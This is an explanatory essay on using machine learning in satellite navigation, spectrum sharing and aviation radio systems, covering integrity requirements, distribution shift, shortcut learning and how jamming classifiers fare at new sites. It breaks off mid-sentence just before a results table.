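# Machine learning in radio and navigation infrastructure: why it fails unexpectedly and what evidence would justify relying on it

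## What do radio and navigation systems require, and where is machine learning used in them?

Radio and navigation infrastructure provides position, time and communication to aircraft, ships, vehicles and networks. It consists of navigation satellites and their receivers, landing aids at airports, mobile networks, and the rules and software that keep transmitters from interfering with one another. Engineers have traditionally used physics and statistics to specify how this equipment behaves. Increasingly, they add learned models, which are programs whose parameters are fitted to data. These models often outperform the older methods in tests, but they can fail without warning when conditions differ from those in the data, and some of the systems they are being added to must be right millions of times in a row. The evidence needed to justify relying on them depends first on what the job requires.

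### Position and time from satellites

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo, work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts a signal along with data on its own orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, which gives a distance and so places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second satellite narrows the sphere to a circle, and a third would nearly settle the matter. But the receiver's own clock is off by an unknown amount, as the European Union (2024) explains in its service document for EGNOS, the European system that broadcasts corrections to GPS. That makes four unknowns, three coordinates and a clock error, so the receiver needs four satellites. For satellite i at known position sᵢ, the measured range is

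ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b + εᵢ

where x is the receiver's position, b its clock error, c the speed of light, and εᵢ everything that spoils the measurement: delays in the upper atmosphere, errors in the satellite's clock and orbit, reflections off buildings, noise. Solving for b gives the time. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver with its position right to a few tens of metres has the time right to about a tenth of a microsecond.

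Many users need GNSS only for the time. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Improving Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (Mohanty and Gao, 2024) lists power grids, telecommunication networks and financial transactions among the systems that GNSS synchronises. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, requires neighbouring 5G cells that alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency to be synchronised to within 3 microseconds, and operators commonly use GNSS receivers to achieve this. Aviation also depends on satellite time. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists fuel computation and text messages between controllers and pilots among the functions that a false date or time can disrupt, and notes that some ground systems use GNSS as their main clock.

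### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares their strength to a couple of light bulbs. A transmitter on the same frequency can therefore jam them by drowning them out, or spoof them by imitating them so that the receiver computes a false position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop receiving. Spoofing is harder to spot, and according to EASA no cockpit alert distinguishes the two. The false position also spreads to other aircraft systems. Terrain-warning systems have issued spurious "pull up" commands to aircraft at safe altitudes, and some crews have responded with steep climbs that no controller had cleared. Misleading positions can persist after the aircraft has left the affected area.

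Data recorded aboard aircraft give the steadiest measure of how common this interference is. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, reports 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025 (a provisional figure), up from 56.1 in 2024 and 39.9 in 2023. Incident reports have risen faster. IATA (2026) counts 67% more reported jamming events in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more reported spoofing events. The two sets of figures are compatible because a spoofed receiver keeps tracking false signals, so a count of lost signals can miss spoofing. IATA is still developing a spoofing measure for its recorded data. The number of incident reports also depends on how willing crews are to file them.

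Interference now also occurs away from war zones. On 9 November 2026, satellite navigation failed for about twenty minutes over the Netherlands and its neighbours. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts the number of affected aircraft at about 50, while UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) relays another analyst's count of about 80. Seven flights bound for Schiphol reported trouble, and all landed safely. The Dutch air traffic control service thinks jamming is the likely cause.

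Aircraft that encounter GNSS interference usually land safely, and EASA does not class the interference as an unsafe condition that would call for mandatory action. The exception is the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed on 25 December 2024, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. Russia's president has attributed the crash to Russian air-defence missiles. But the crew had already lost GPS and failed twice to land at Grozny in fog, and two navigation specialists whom Hunt interviewed think that with working GPS the aircraft would probably have been on the ground by then. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future, so anyone who fits a model to radio data now has to treat it as part of normal conditions.

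### Sharing the spectrum

Most interference is accidental, and regulators prevent it by separating transmitters in frequency, place, time or power. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, divides the spectrum among services, and national authorities license the users. Separation is never perfect, because a transmitter leaks some power outside its channel and a receiver's filter lets in some power from neighbouring channels.

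The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to a runway with radio beams from the ground. The beam that marks the runway's centreline uses frequencies just above the FM broadcasting band. SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), Sierra Leone's national edition of the international rules, requires the aircraft's receiver to withstand an FM signal of +15 dBm at 88–102 MHz but only −10 dBm, about 300 times weaker, at 107.9 MHz. A station at the top of the FM band must therefore be weaker, or farther from the approach path, than one lower in the band. Planners have to predict how strong its signal will be along that path, and they add a safety margin.

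Fixed margins leave spectrum unused. Newer schemes use a spectrum-sharing controller, software that grants and withdraws channels as demand changes and protected users come and go. In the American 3.5 GHz band, this software has to move commercial users off the affected frequencies when sensors detect a naval radar.

### What aviation demands of a navigation signal

Aviation has the most exact vocabulary for trust in a position. *Accuracy* is how close the computed position is to the true one, and *availability* is the share of time the system can provide a position fit for use. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms in much the same way for road vehicles. *Continuity* is the probability that a service working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. *Integrity* is the trust a user can place in the output, including a timely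 warning when it should not be used. Two more quantities make integrity measurable. The *alert limit* is the largest error the operation can tolerate without a warning, and the *time to alert* is the longest allowed delay before that warning arrives.

An outage reduces availability but doesn't affect integrity. ESSP's *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), from the company that operates EGNOS, maps the year's availability both with and without 13–17 October, because the service went down that month. Pilots who lost the service had no guidance from EGNOS, which is a nuisance, but false guidance would have been dangerous.

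The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the figures in Annex 10 to its founding convention. In a Category I precision approach, satellite or ground signals guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet above the runway, by which point the pilot must see it. The European Union's service document restates the figures for this approach as follows.

| Requirement | Category I precision approach |
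|---|---|
| Accuracy, 95% of the time | 16.0 m horizontal; 6.0 to 4.0 m vertical |
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontal; 35 to 10 m vertical |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity | 1 − 2×10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Continuity | 1 − 8×10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* also gives a time to alert of six seconds. The integrity requirement matters most here. It limits integrity risk, the probability that an error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, to 2×10⁻⁷ per approach, or one approach in five million.

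Good accuracy does not ensure that. If vertical errors followed a bell curve with 95% of them inside 6 metres, an error of 35 metres would be more than eleven standard deviations from the mean and would in practice never occur. Errors that large happen when something goes wrong, such as a satellite clock failing or the ionosphere being disturbed, and the everyday spread of errors is almost no help in estimating how often that happens. Aviation therefore relies on monitoring. Ground stations check the satellites, and the receiver continuously computes a bound on its own error, called the protection level, and compares it with the alert limit.

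The rules for ground-based guidance can be stricter still. The SLCAA text allows the best grade of ILS glide path, the beam that sets the angle of descent, to radiate false guidance in no more than one landing in two billion. The transmitter's monitor must cut off a faulty glide path within 6 seconds for Category I and 2 seconds for Categories II and III, which bring the aircraft lower before the pilot needs to see the runway.

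CAAP (2023), the Philippine aviation authority, states in its version of the annex that the satellite figures assume a fault-free receiver, with no failures of its own that affect integrity. The figures therefore cover only the signal and don't account for the new source of error that a learned model introduces inside the receiver.

Second, regulators have tolerated a navigation signal that drops out more often than it should, but that is no precedent for tolerating one that misleads users. Even in the core of its service area, EGNOS commits only to a continuity risk (the chance of a dropout) below 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds, about twelve times what ICAO's annex allows. ICAO's guidance lets authorities publish approaches anyway if they put operational precautions in place. The European Union reports no such shortfall for integrity, the requirement that covers misleading signals.

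### Learned models and declared conditions

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train one, engineers collect examples, say short recordings of satellite signals, each with the label "clean" or "jammed". An optimisation program then adjusts the parameters θ to make the average error over the n examples as small as it can:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

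Here xᵢ is a recording, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between the output and the label. The same method can train a model to predict a number, such as the delay of a signal. Reinforcement learning uses no labels, and the program adjusts the model by trial and error to increase a reward.

Older machine learning relied on features that engineers chose by hand. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, extracts features from raw data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits this change with cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26% to under 3%. Because engineers do not specify these features, they cannot easily tell what the output depends on.

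A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so engineers set some of the data aside before training and measure errors only on that. If a model mislabels 100 of 10,000 held-out recordings, its estimated error rate is 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only for new recordings from the same mix of situations as the training data, which is called the training distribution.

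Mohanty and Gao count adaptability among the attractions of learned methods in GNSS. Conventional receivers often assume that noise follows a bell curve. Signal reflections in cities violate that assumption, and a model fitted to city data doesn't need it. However, the National Academies describe a drone-racing controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human pilots after the course changed slightly. A model fitted to data depends on that data instead of on an engineer's assumptions.

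Engineers usually respond by declaring an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system should work and for which its makers offer evidence. For a camera-based landing aid, it might specify daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways with standard markings. Conventional navigation has long had such declarations under other names. The European Union's performance figures for EGNOS are for a compliant receiver with a clear view of the sky above 5 degrees, and its coverage maps exclude days of strong geomagnetic storms. The EU also warns that the aviation integrity model is not valid for ships, because port structures, bridges and other vessels block and reflect the signals. Engineers can use physics to identify the conditions that matter for EGNOS, but they may not know which ones matter for a learned model, so the declared domain can omit an important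 condition.

### Where learned models are used or proposed

How much evidence is needed to rely on a model depends on who or what acts on its output, and on whether a wrong output would be merely costly or dangerous, meaning that acting on it could cause harm.

Air traffic-flow planning is one of the lower-risk uses of machine learning. Models forecast demand for airports and airspace hours ahead and suggest delays or new routes to human planners. The US Federal Aviation Administration is among the organizations pursuing such tools. A poor forecast wastes fuel and can overload a sector of airspace, but controllers still keep aircraft apart minute by minute.

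Software that transcribes controllers' speech also starts as an advisory tool. It turns spoken clearances into text for the controller's screen, or checks a pilot's readback against the instruction. A controller who notices a wrong flight level can correct it. But if the text passes straight into the flight data that conflict-warning software uses, the same mistake can hide a conflict.

Models that predict propagation and interference can likewise either advise a person or form part of an automated system. They use maps of terrain and buildings to estimate how much a signal will weaken along its path. A network planner uses the estimate to site masts, but in a spectrum-sharing controller it determines who may transmit. Underestimating the loss wastes spectrum, while overestimating it allows transmissions that interfere with a protected receiver. How serious the interference is depends on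 whether that receiver belongs to a broadband customer or a radar.

In cities, learned models help a receiver choose which satellite signals to use. Buildings block the direct path and reflect the signal, so the measured distance is too long. A model labels each signal as direct or reflected, based on its strength, the satellite's elevation and its agreement with the other signals. The receiver then drops or down-weights the suspect signals before computing a position, without anyone seeing the labels. A reflected signal labelled as direct can shift the position by tens of metres. Wrongly discarding direct signals weakens the satellite geometry, which makes the position less accurate, or leaves fewer than the four satellites a fix requires. These errors are an annoyance for a pedestrian but could put an automated vehicle in the wrong lane.

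Interference detection uses similar measurements, or the raw spectrum, to classify signals as clean, jammed or spoofed. At a ground monitoring station, it alerts staff, who can send someone to investigate. In a receiver, it can switch off satellite navigation. Both kinds of error are harmful in a receiver, because a missed spoofer leaves a false position in use and a false alarm discards a correct one, perhaps during a landing approach.

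The models with the most autonomy are in mobile networks, where decisions must be made within milliseconds, too fast for a person to act. A neural receiver replaces several hand-designed stages of a base station's signal processing with one network that turns received samples into estimates of the transmitted bits. In beam management, a model uses a few measurements to predict which of an antenna's many narrow beams will reach a phone best, which avoids trying them all. Most errors by these models do little harm. Error-checking codes catch nearly all wrongly decoded data, which is then sent again, and a badly chosen beam shows up as a weak signal. The user sees a slower or dropped connection, which is dangerous when the connection carries an emergency call or the control signals for a machine.

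Camera-based landing guidance leaves far less room for error. A network finds the runway's corners in an image from the aircraft, and geometry converts their positions into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Developers propose this method for runways without an ILS and as an independent check where GNSS is unreliable. The result can be displayed to advise the pilot or fed to an autopilot. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, an autopilot using its output would steer toward the taxiway close to the ground, leaving the pilot seconds to notice. If such a system is to stand in for Category I guidance, the obvious standard is the Annex 10 requirement that no more than one approach in five million have an error beyond the alert limit without a warning within six seconds.

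## Why do learned models fail outside the conditions they were trained on?

A camera-based landing aid that makes hardly any errors on 100,000 held-out images may still fail on runways, weather or cameras unlike those in its training data, because a held-out test covers only the training distribution. Call that distribution P. The test estimates

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ]

which is the penalty to expect from model f on the next example from P. More held-out examples make the estimate sharper. But if the examples in use come from a different distribution Q, the quantity that matters is R_Q(f), and neither the training nor the test has involved it.

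D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a held-out test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, P. Even when conditions stay the same, a model can perform well in aggregate and still fail consistently in rare cases. If severe ionospheric disturbance accounts for one training recording in 1,000, a model that gets every such recording wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training does almost nothing to correct those errors.

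A *distribution shift* is a difference between P and the conditions of use. Many shifts are harmless. *Brittleness* is a large, hard-to-predict loss of performance after a change that a competent engineer would consider modest, such as a new antenna.

### Three ways conditions can change

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays fixed. For example, a jammer that sweeps across the GPS band faster than any in the training data produces a new spectrum, but the correct label is still "jammed".

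In *label shift*, the classes become more or less common, but recordings within each class look the same as before. For example, developers might build a jamming detector using equal numbers of clean and jammed recordings. If it catches 95% of the jammed recordings and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean ones, 95% of its alarms on a balanced test set are genuine. In service, perhaps one recording in 1,000 contains jamming. The same detector then raises genuine alarms on 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.1%, of recordings and false alarms on 0.05 × 0.999, or about 5%, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine.

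*Concept shift* changes the correct answer for the same input. In a suburb, a strong signal from a satellite 40 degrees above the horizon has almost certainly arrived directly. Between glass towers, a signal with the same strength and elevation may well be a reflection. A model fitted in the suburb will label that reflection as direct, and more suburban data will reinforce the mistake. Label shift is much easier to repair, because an engineer who knows how common each class has become can correct the output probabilities with Bayes' rule, without retraining the model.

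Moving a detector to a new airport can cause all three at once, which makes failures hard to diagnose. *Wireless Foundation Models* (Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez et al., 2026), a survey of large pretrained radio models, found a similar problem in published comparisons. The studies differ in so many ways, including the kind of shift, that it is hard to tell which design choices help a model transfer.

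### Accidental cues

Shift does the most harm when a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer only under the training conditions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, because the moons were smaller, so tests that keep that arrangement cannot show which rule a network has learned.

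Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and it used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

Models learn shortcuts because training reinforces anything that lowers the penalty for errors. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual penalty for classification also tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind seldom helps because it contains the same accidental relationship.

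Models trained on radio data can fail in new conditions because every recording carries traces of the receiver that made it. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) lists the receiver's own hardware flaws among the obstacles to radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by tiny imperfections in its signal. *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023) reports that even turning a radio off and on again can disrupt these methods.

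However, a model can encode an accidental cue without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 large pretrained pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models organised the images more by centre than by biology, much as a radio model might organise recordings by receiver. According to the review, this alone does not establish that a model relies on a shortcut. Stronger evidence comes from manipulating the cue or breaking its link with the label. When experimenters deliberately tied centre to label, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors.

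*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that could search the web or run code. A cue planted in factual training questions later set off needless searches on mathematics problems. A cue planted in mathematics problems had little effect on factual questions, and its largest effect was a tenth as big as the first cue's. A model therefore won't necessarily pick up every accidental cue in its data, but engineers may not be able to predict which ones it will.

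### A jamming detector with two cues

Suppose engineers train a jamming detector on recordings from one airport. The jammer's spectral signature identifies jamming with 90% accuracy at every site. At this airport, the receiver's amplifier also produces a faint tone when interference is strong, and the tone identifies jamming with 98% accuracy. Receivers elsewhere never produce the tone, so a detector that relies on it would label every recording from other sites clean. If half of those recordings contained jamming, its accuracy would be 50%.

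| Detector uses | Held-out test at training site | Any other site | Average over 20 sites, including the training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Receiver's tone | 98% | 50% | 52.4% |

On 10,000 held-out recordings from the training airport, the spectral detector makes about 1,000 mistakes and the tone detector about 200, so the engineers choose the tone detector. The difference is more than twenty times its sampling error, so a larger test at the same airport would only make them more confident in the wrong choice. The tone detector is right about 98% of the time at the training airport but 50% elsewhere, while the spectral detector is right about 90% of the time in both settings. If s is the share of use at the training airport, the tone detector is better overall only when 98s + 50(1 − s) exceeds 90, which requires s to be above five-sixths.

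Giving the model both cues doesn't solve the problem. If the cues err independently, then when they disagree at the training airport, the odds that the tone is right are 0.98 × 0.10 to 0.02 × 0.90, or about 5.4 to 1. The most accurate rule at that airport is therefore to follow the tone even when the spectrum disagrees. At another site, a model using these odds would assign a probability of 84% to "clean" for a jammed recording whose tone indicates "clean", even if the spectrum plainly shows the jammer.

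Recordings from a second site would expose the fault, and the spectral detector would score higher once those recordings made up more than a sixth of the test set. But the engineers would have to choose the site carefully, because one with an identical receiver might share the quirk.

### Equal scores, different models

In this example the training data favour the wrong cue, so retraining would reproduce the fault. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from *underspecification*, where the data do not settle which rule the model should learn. If the tone were right only 90% of the time at the training airport, a model could score 90% by using either cue. Which cue it learned would depend on the random seed, a number that controls arbitrary details of training such as the starting values of the model's parameters or the order of its training examples.

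D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's score on the standard test was a poor guide to its score on corrupted images. They also trained ten networks to detect eye disease from retinal photographs, and the networks' performance varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. For a simplified kind of network, they showed mathematically that a small shift in the data, chosen to harm one run, can triple its error while hardly affecting another run with indistinguishable test error.

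Models that are pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task can also fail outside their training conditions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on statements about the geometry of the world's cities. They fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, then tested it on questions that mixed cities from both groups. Pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models that failed on these questions did as well on ordinary held-out questions as those that succeeded. Copying a good model's internal representation into a poor one improved the poor model's accuracy on mixed questions, but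 training it to imitate the good model's outputs did not. The difference was therefore in the models' internal structure, which ordinary tests of their outputs did not reveal.

The effect also appears in a production speech model, which Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings with six seeds. The word error rates on held-out audiobooks differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the best seed on audiobooks was the worst there. The seed also affected how unequally the model performed across groups of speakers. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced that effect but did not remove it. A developer who fine-tunes such a model to transcribe controllers' speech could have the same problem.

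Differences between training runs are not always large. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that across fifty pretraining runs of language models, accuracy at each model size was generally consistent between random seeds, apart from two outlying runs. However, that comparison used standard benchmark tasks, and the 50 image classifiers also agreed on a standard benchmark.

Because of underspecification, test evidence for a learned model applies only to the particular set of parameters tested. If the supplier retrains the model by the same recipe, the buyer may no longer be able to rely on earlier tests under unusual conditions, even if the held-out score is the same.

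### Does pretraining on more data solve the problem?

Pretraining on huge and varied datasets might leave little outside the training distribution, and there is some evidence that it helps. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, pretrained on far more data, which scored 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model. But the larger model's results still varied with the random seed. On images with reduced contrast, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

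Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues see increasing signs that large pretrained radio models learn something reusable, though the strength of the evidence varies considerably between tasks and kinds of test. They warn that success on tasks very similar to the pretraining data may reflect transfer only within a narrow family of tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) notes that standardised ways of evaluating these models remain limited.

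*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models on simulated physics, varying the scale of a system's dynamics separately from the complexity of its starting conditions. The models did not generalise consistently beyond their training data, and how much their performance dropped depended on which of the two changed and on the equations involved. A radio model might likewise work in a new city but fail with a new antenna, and a test that changed both would not show which one caused the failure.

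### Confidence far from the data

Failures on unfamiliar inputs would matter less if the model's stated confidence fell at the same time. A classifier usually computes a score f_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very common type of classifier, scaling up almost any input eventually drives the probability of one class towards 1. The network is built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest class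 score and the others grows roughly in proportion to the factor. With two classes, a gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Multiplying the input by five then widens the gap to about 10, which corresponds to 99.995%, although the network has no better evidence than before.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to digitised radio signals, whose values can't exceed the converter's maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for images, but researchers have still found networks that give confident answers to meaningless images. Overconfidence also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

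Kang and colleagues later found, across eight datasets, that the predictions of ordinary networks usually drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer the model could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output is determined by the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to deceive the network.

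They describe this constant as maximally cautious, but whether it is safe depends on the training data. For a classifier, the constant is the mix of labels in those data. If half of a jamming detector's training recordings contained jamming, its output on unfamiliar inputs would drift towards a 50% probability of jamming, which could reasonably prompt a warning. If 99% of the recordings were clean, its output would drift towards a 99% probability that the signal is clean, which is the wrong direction for safety.

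Models that predict a number may also produce outputs that grow without limit as inputs move further from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer-normalisation step, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from that data. The proof is for infinitely wide networks, but small real networks behaved the same way in experiments. A bounded output can still be wrong. For example, a learned range correction that levels off at 60 metres could push the position error past a 40-metre alert limit.

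A model that behaves well on inputs far from its training data may still rely on shortcuts, because the inputs that expose them can look ordinary. For example, a detector that relies on a telltale tone can miss a jammed recording that lacks the tone but otherwise resembles the training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in a language model's training data lead to consistent, highly confident errors, which persist in larger models.

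### Events nobody foresaw

Rare events test the average-error approach hardest. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, argue that statistical learning has strong limits when the event is also one that nobody anticipated. A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. They consider a learned controller that has to keep it running through, say, a natural disaster unlike anything in its data. If D is such an event, with probability ε, and L is the loss that training tries to minimise, they prove that D's contribution to the average loss vanishes as the event becomes rarer:

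∫_D L dP → 0 as ε → 0

If the loss during an event of probability ε can't exceed M, the event adds at most εM to the average loss. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion and a loss a million times that of an ordinary decision adds only 0.001 to an average loss of about 1. A 0.2% improvement in ordinary performance would reduce the average loss more than handling the disaster perfectly.

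The training data probably won't contain the event, and engineers can't simulate what they haven't imagined. Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that the only remaining option within statistical learning is for the model to keep learning during operation. But that involves trial and error, which could cut off communications at a critical moment during disaster relief.

The argument is sound if the loss function stays fixed as the event becomes rarer. But an engineer can keep D's contribution from vanishing by raising its penalty in proportion to its rarity. Matthiesen and colleagues answer that scientists can't compute the probabilities of unforeseen events, so nobody knows what weight to use. That is a fair answer for unforeseen events, but it doesn't cover rare events that engineers can already name, such as jamming during a landing, which they leave to conventional design methods.

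The paper also makes a weaker argument, based on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. It concludes that a controller that is optimal in normal conditions is unlikely to be optimal after an event such as an earthquake. But radio environments are only a small part of all possible problems, and the same physics governs them before and after the event. The operator also doesn't need an optimal controller, only one that works.

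The result mainly concerns what training rewards. A model may still cope with an event that training never rewarded it for handling, if the event is similar enough to ordinary operation. Matthiesen and colleagues concede that large language models generalise beyond their training data in ways that statistical learning theory doesn't adequately explain, and that such models might handle many unforeseen events. The result therefore removes one reason to expect a learned controller to succeed, but does not prove that it will fail. To improve transfer to new conditions, they recommend causal features, whose relationship to the outcome stays the same when conditions change. The jammer's spectral signature is a causal feature, unlike the amplifier's tone.

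### Classical algorithms fail too

Supporters of learned models can fairly object that hand-designed algorithms also fail when their assumptions break. For example, an energy detector, one of the simplest ways to check whether a radio channel is in use, averages the received power over many samples and compares the result with a threshold just above the expected noise. With 10,000 independent samples, the average varies by about 1%, so a threshold 2.3% above the noise gives false alarms about 1% of the time. If a faulty power supply nearby raises the noise by one decibel, or 26%, the detector will report almost every empty channel as occupied.

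Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a textbook epidemic model with two parameters, a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

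However, engineers can do more about these failures when a model's assumptions are explicit. The energy detector's threshold formula contains an explicit assumption about the noise power, so an engineer can measure the noise in a channel known to be empty and correct the threshold. Epidemiologists can estimate the duration of infection from patient data and the transmission rate from data on social contacts, because each parameter stands for something in the world. The jamming detector's assumption that a faint tone means interference may be spread across millions of parameters that don't individually stand for anything, and its developers may not know that the detector makes this assumption.

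Writing an assumption down doesn't always make it possible to check. Satellite receivers commonly compare measurements from five or more satellites and look for one that doesn't fit. Traditional versions of this test assume that only one satellite is faulty at a time. A spoofer that imitates all the satellites consistently can pass the test, and the receiver can't detect the spoofing from the measured distances alone. Designers know about this weakness, so they can add an independent check, such as an inertial sensor or a measurement of the direction the signals come from.

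Conventional receivers often assume that noise follows a bell curve, even in cities, where this is false, and knowing that it is false doesn't fix the problem. The case for a learned model is strongest in places like these, provided its developers can find out which cues it uses.

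## How large are the failures when radio and navigation models meet new conditions?

In published experiments, the loss of performance under new conditions ranges from almost none to nearly total. Some neural receivers perform almost as well when the radio path changes. A jamming classifier that is right 99% of the time at one test site can be right less than 5% of the time at another site on the same island. The size of the loss depends mainly on what changed and whether the training data contained anything like it.

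### Jamming classifiers away from home

Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, collected about 1.5 million recordings beside two German highways, in indoor test halls and in the Austrian Alps. They compared 20 kinds of model, training and testing each on recordings from the same dataset. To see how a model performs under new conditions, they also trained one image-recognition network, which classifies pictures of the radio spectrum over time, on each of six highway and indoor datasets in turn and tested it on all six.

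The network labelled 99.9% of recordings correctly on the highways where it had trained. That accuracy means little at the first highway, where only 253 of 197,827 recordings contained interference, because a program that always answered "clean" would score 99.87%. For that highway, Heublein and colleagues prefer the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to catching interference than to avoiding false alarms. The best model scored 0.95. An accuracy of 99.9% is a strong result at the second highway, where about 6% of recordings contained jamming and always answering "clean" would score about 94%.

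Networks trained indoors did so badly on the highways that the paper calls the transfer ineffective. The jammers, the site, the reflections and sometimes the antenna all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does show that the antenna and the reflections both matter. Two antennas side by side in the hall recorded visibly different patterns from the same jamming signal, and reflections lowered accuracy indoors even when the training and test recordings came from the same dataset. In the Alps, where the task was only to distinguish interference from clean signals using cheap sensors, outlier detectors scored between 50% and 70%. Heublein and colleagues again attribute this to reflections.

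Training on all six datasets together gave an accuracy of about 91%. Two less demanding remedies also helped. Randomly flipping the training pictures, adding noise, changing their brightness and zooming in made no difference on the home dataset but clearly improved results on the others. The second remedy, *domain adaptation*, uses recordings from the new site, usually without labels, to make the network's internal representations of the two sites more alike. On the simpler task of separating interference from clean signals, the best of 24 adaptation methods reached up to 90% when adapting from the hall to the first highway.

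The same laboratory later measured the effect of a move more precisely. At Jammertest, an event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, the authorities allow outdoor jamming and spoofing on a published schedule. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, recorded these transmissions in two test areas with a single-antenna receiver and a four-antenna array. They then trained models to identify the type of interference. With the weakest jammers excluded, the models' accuracy was as follows:

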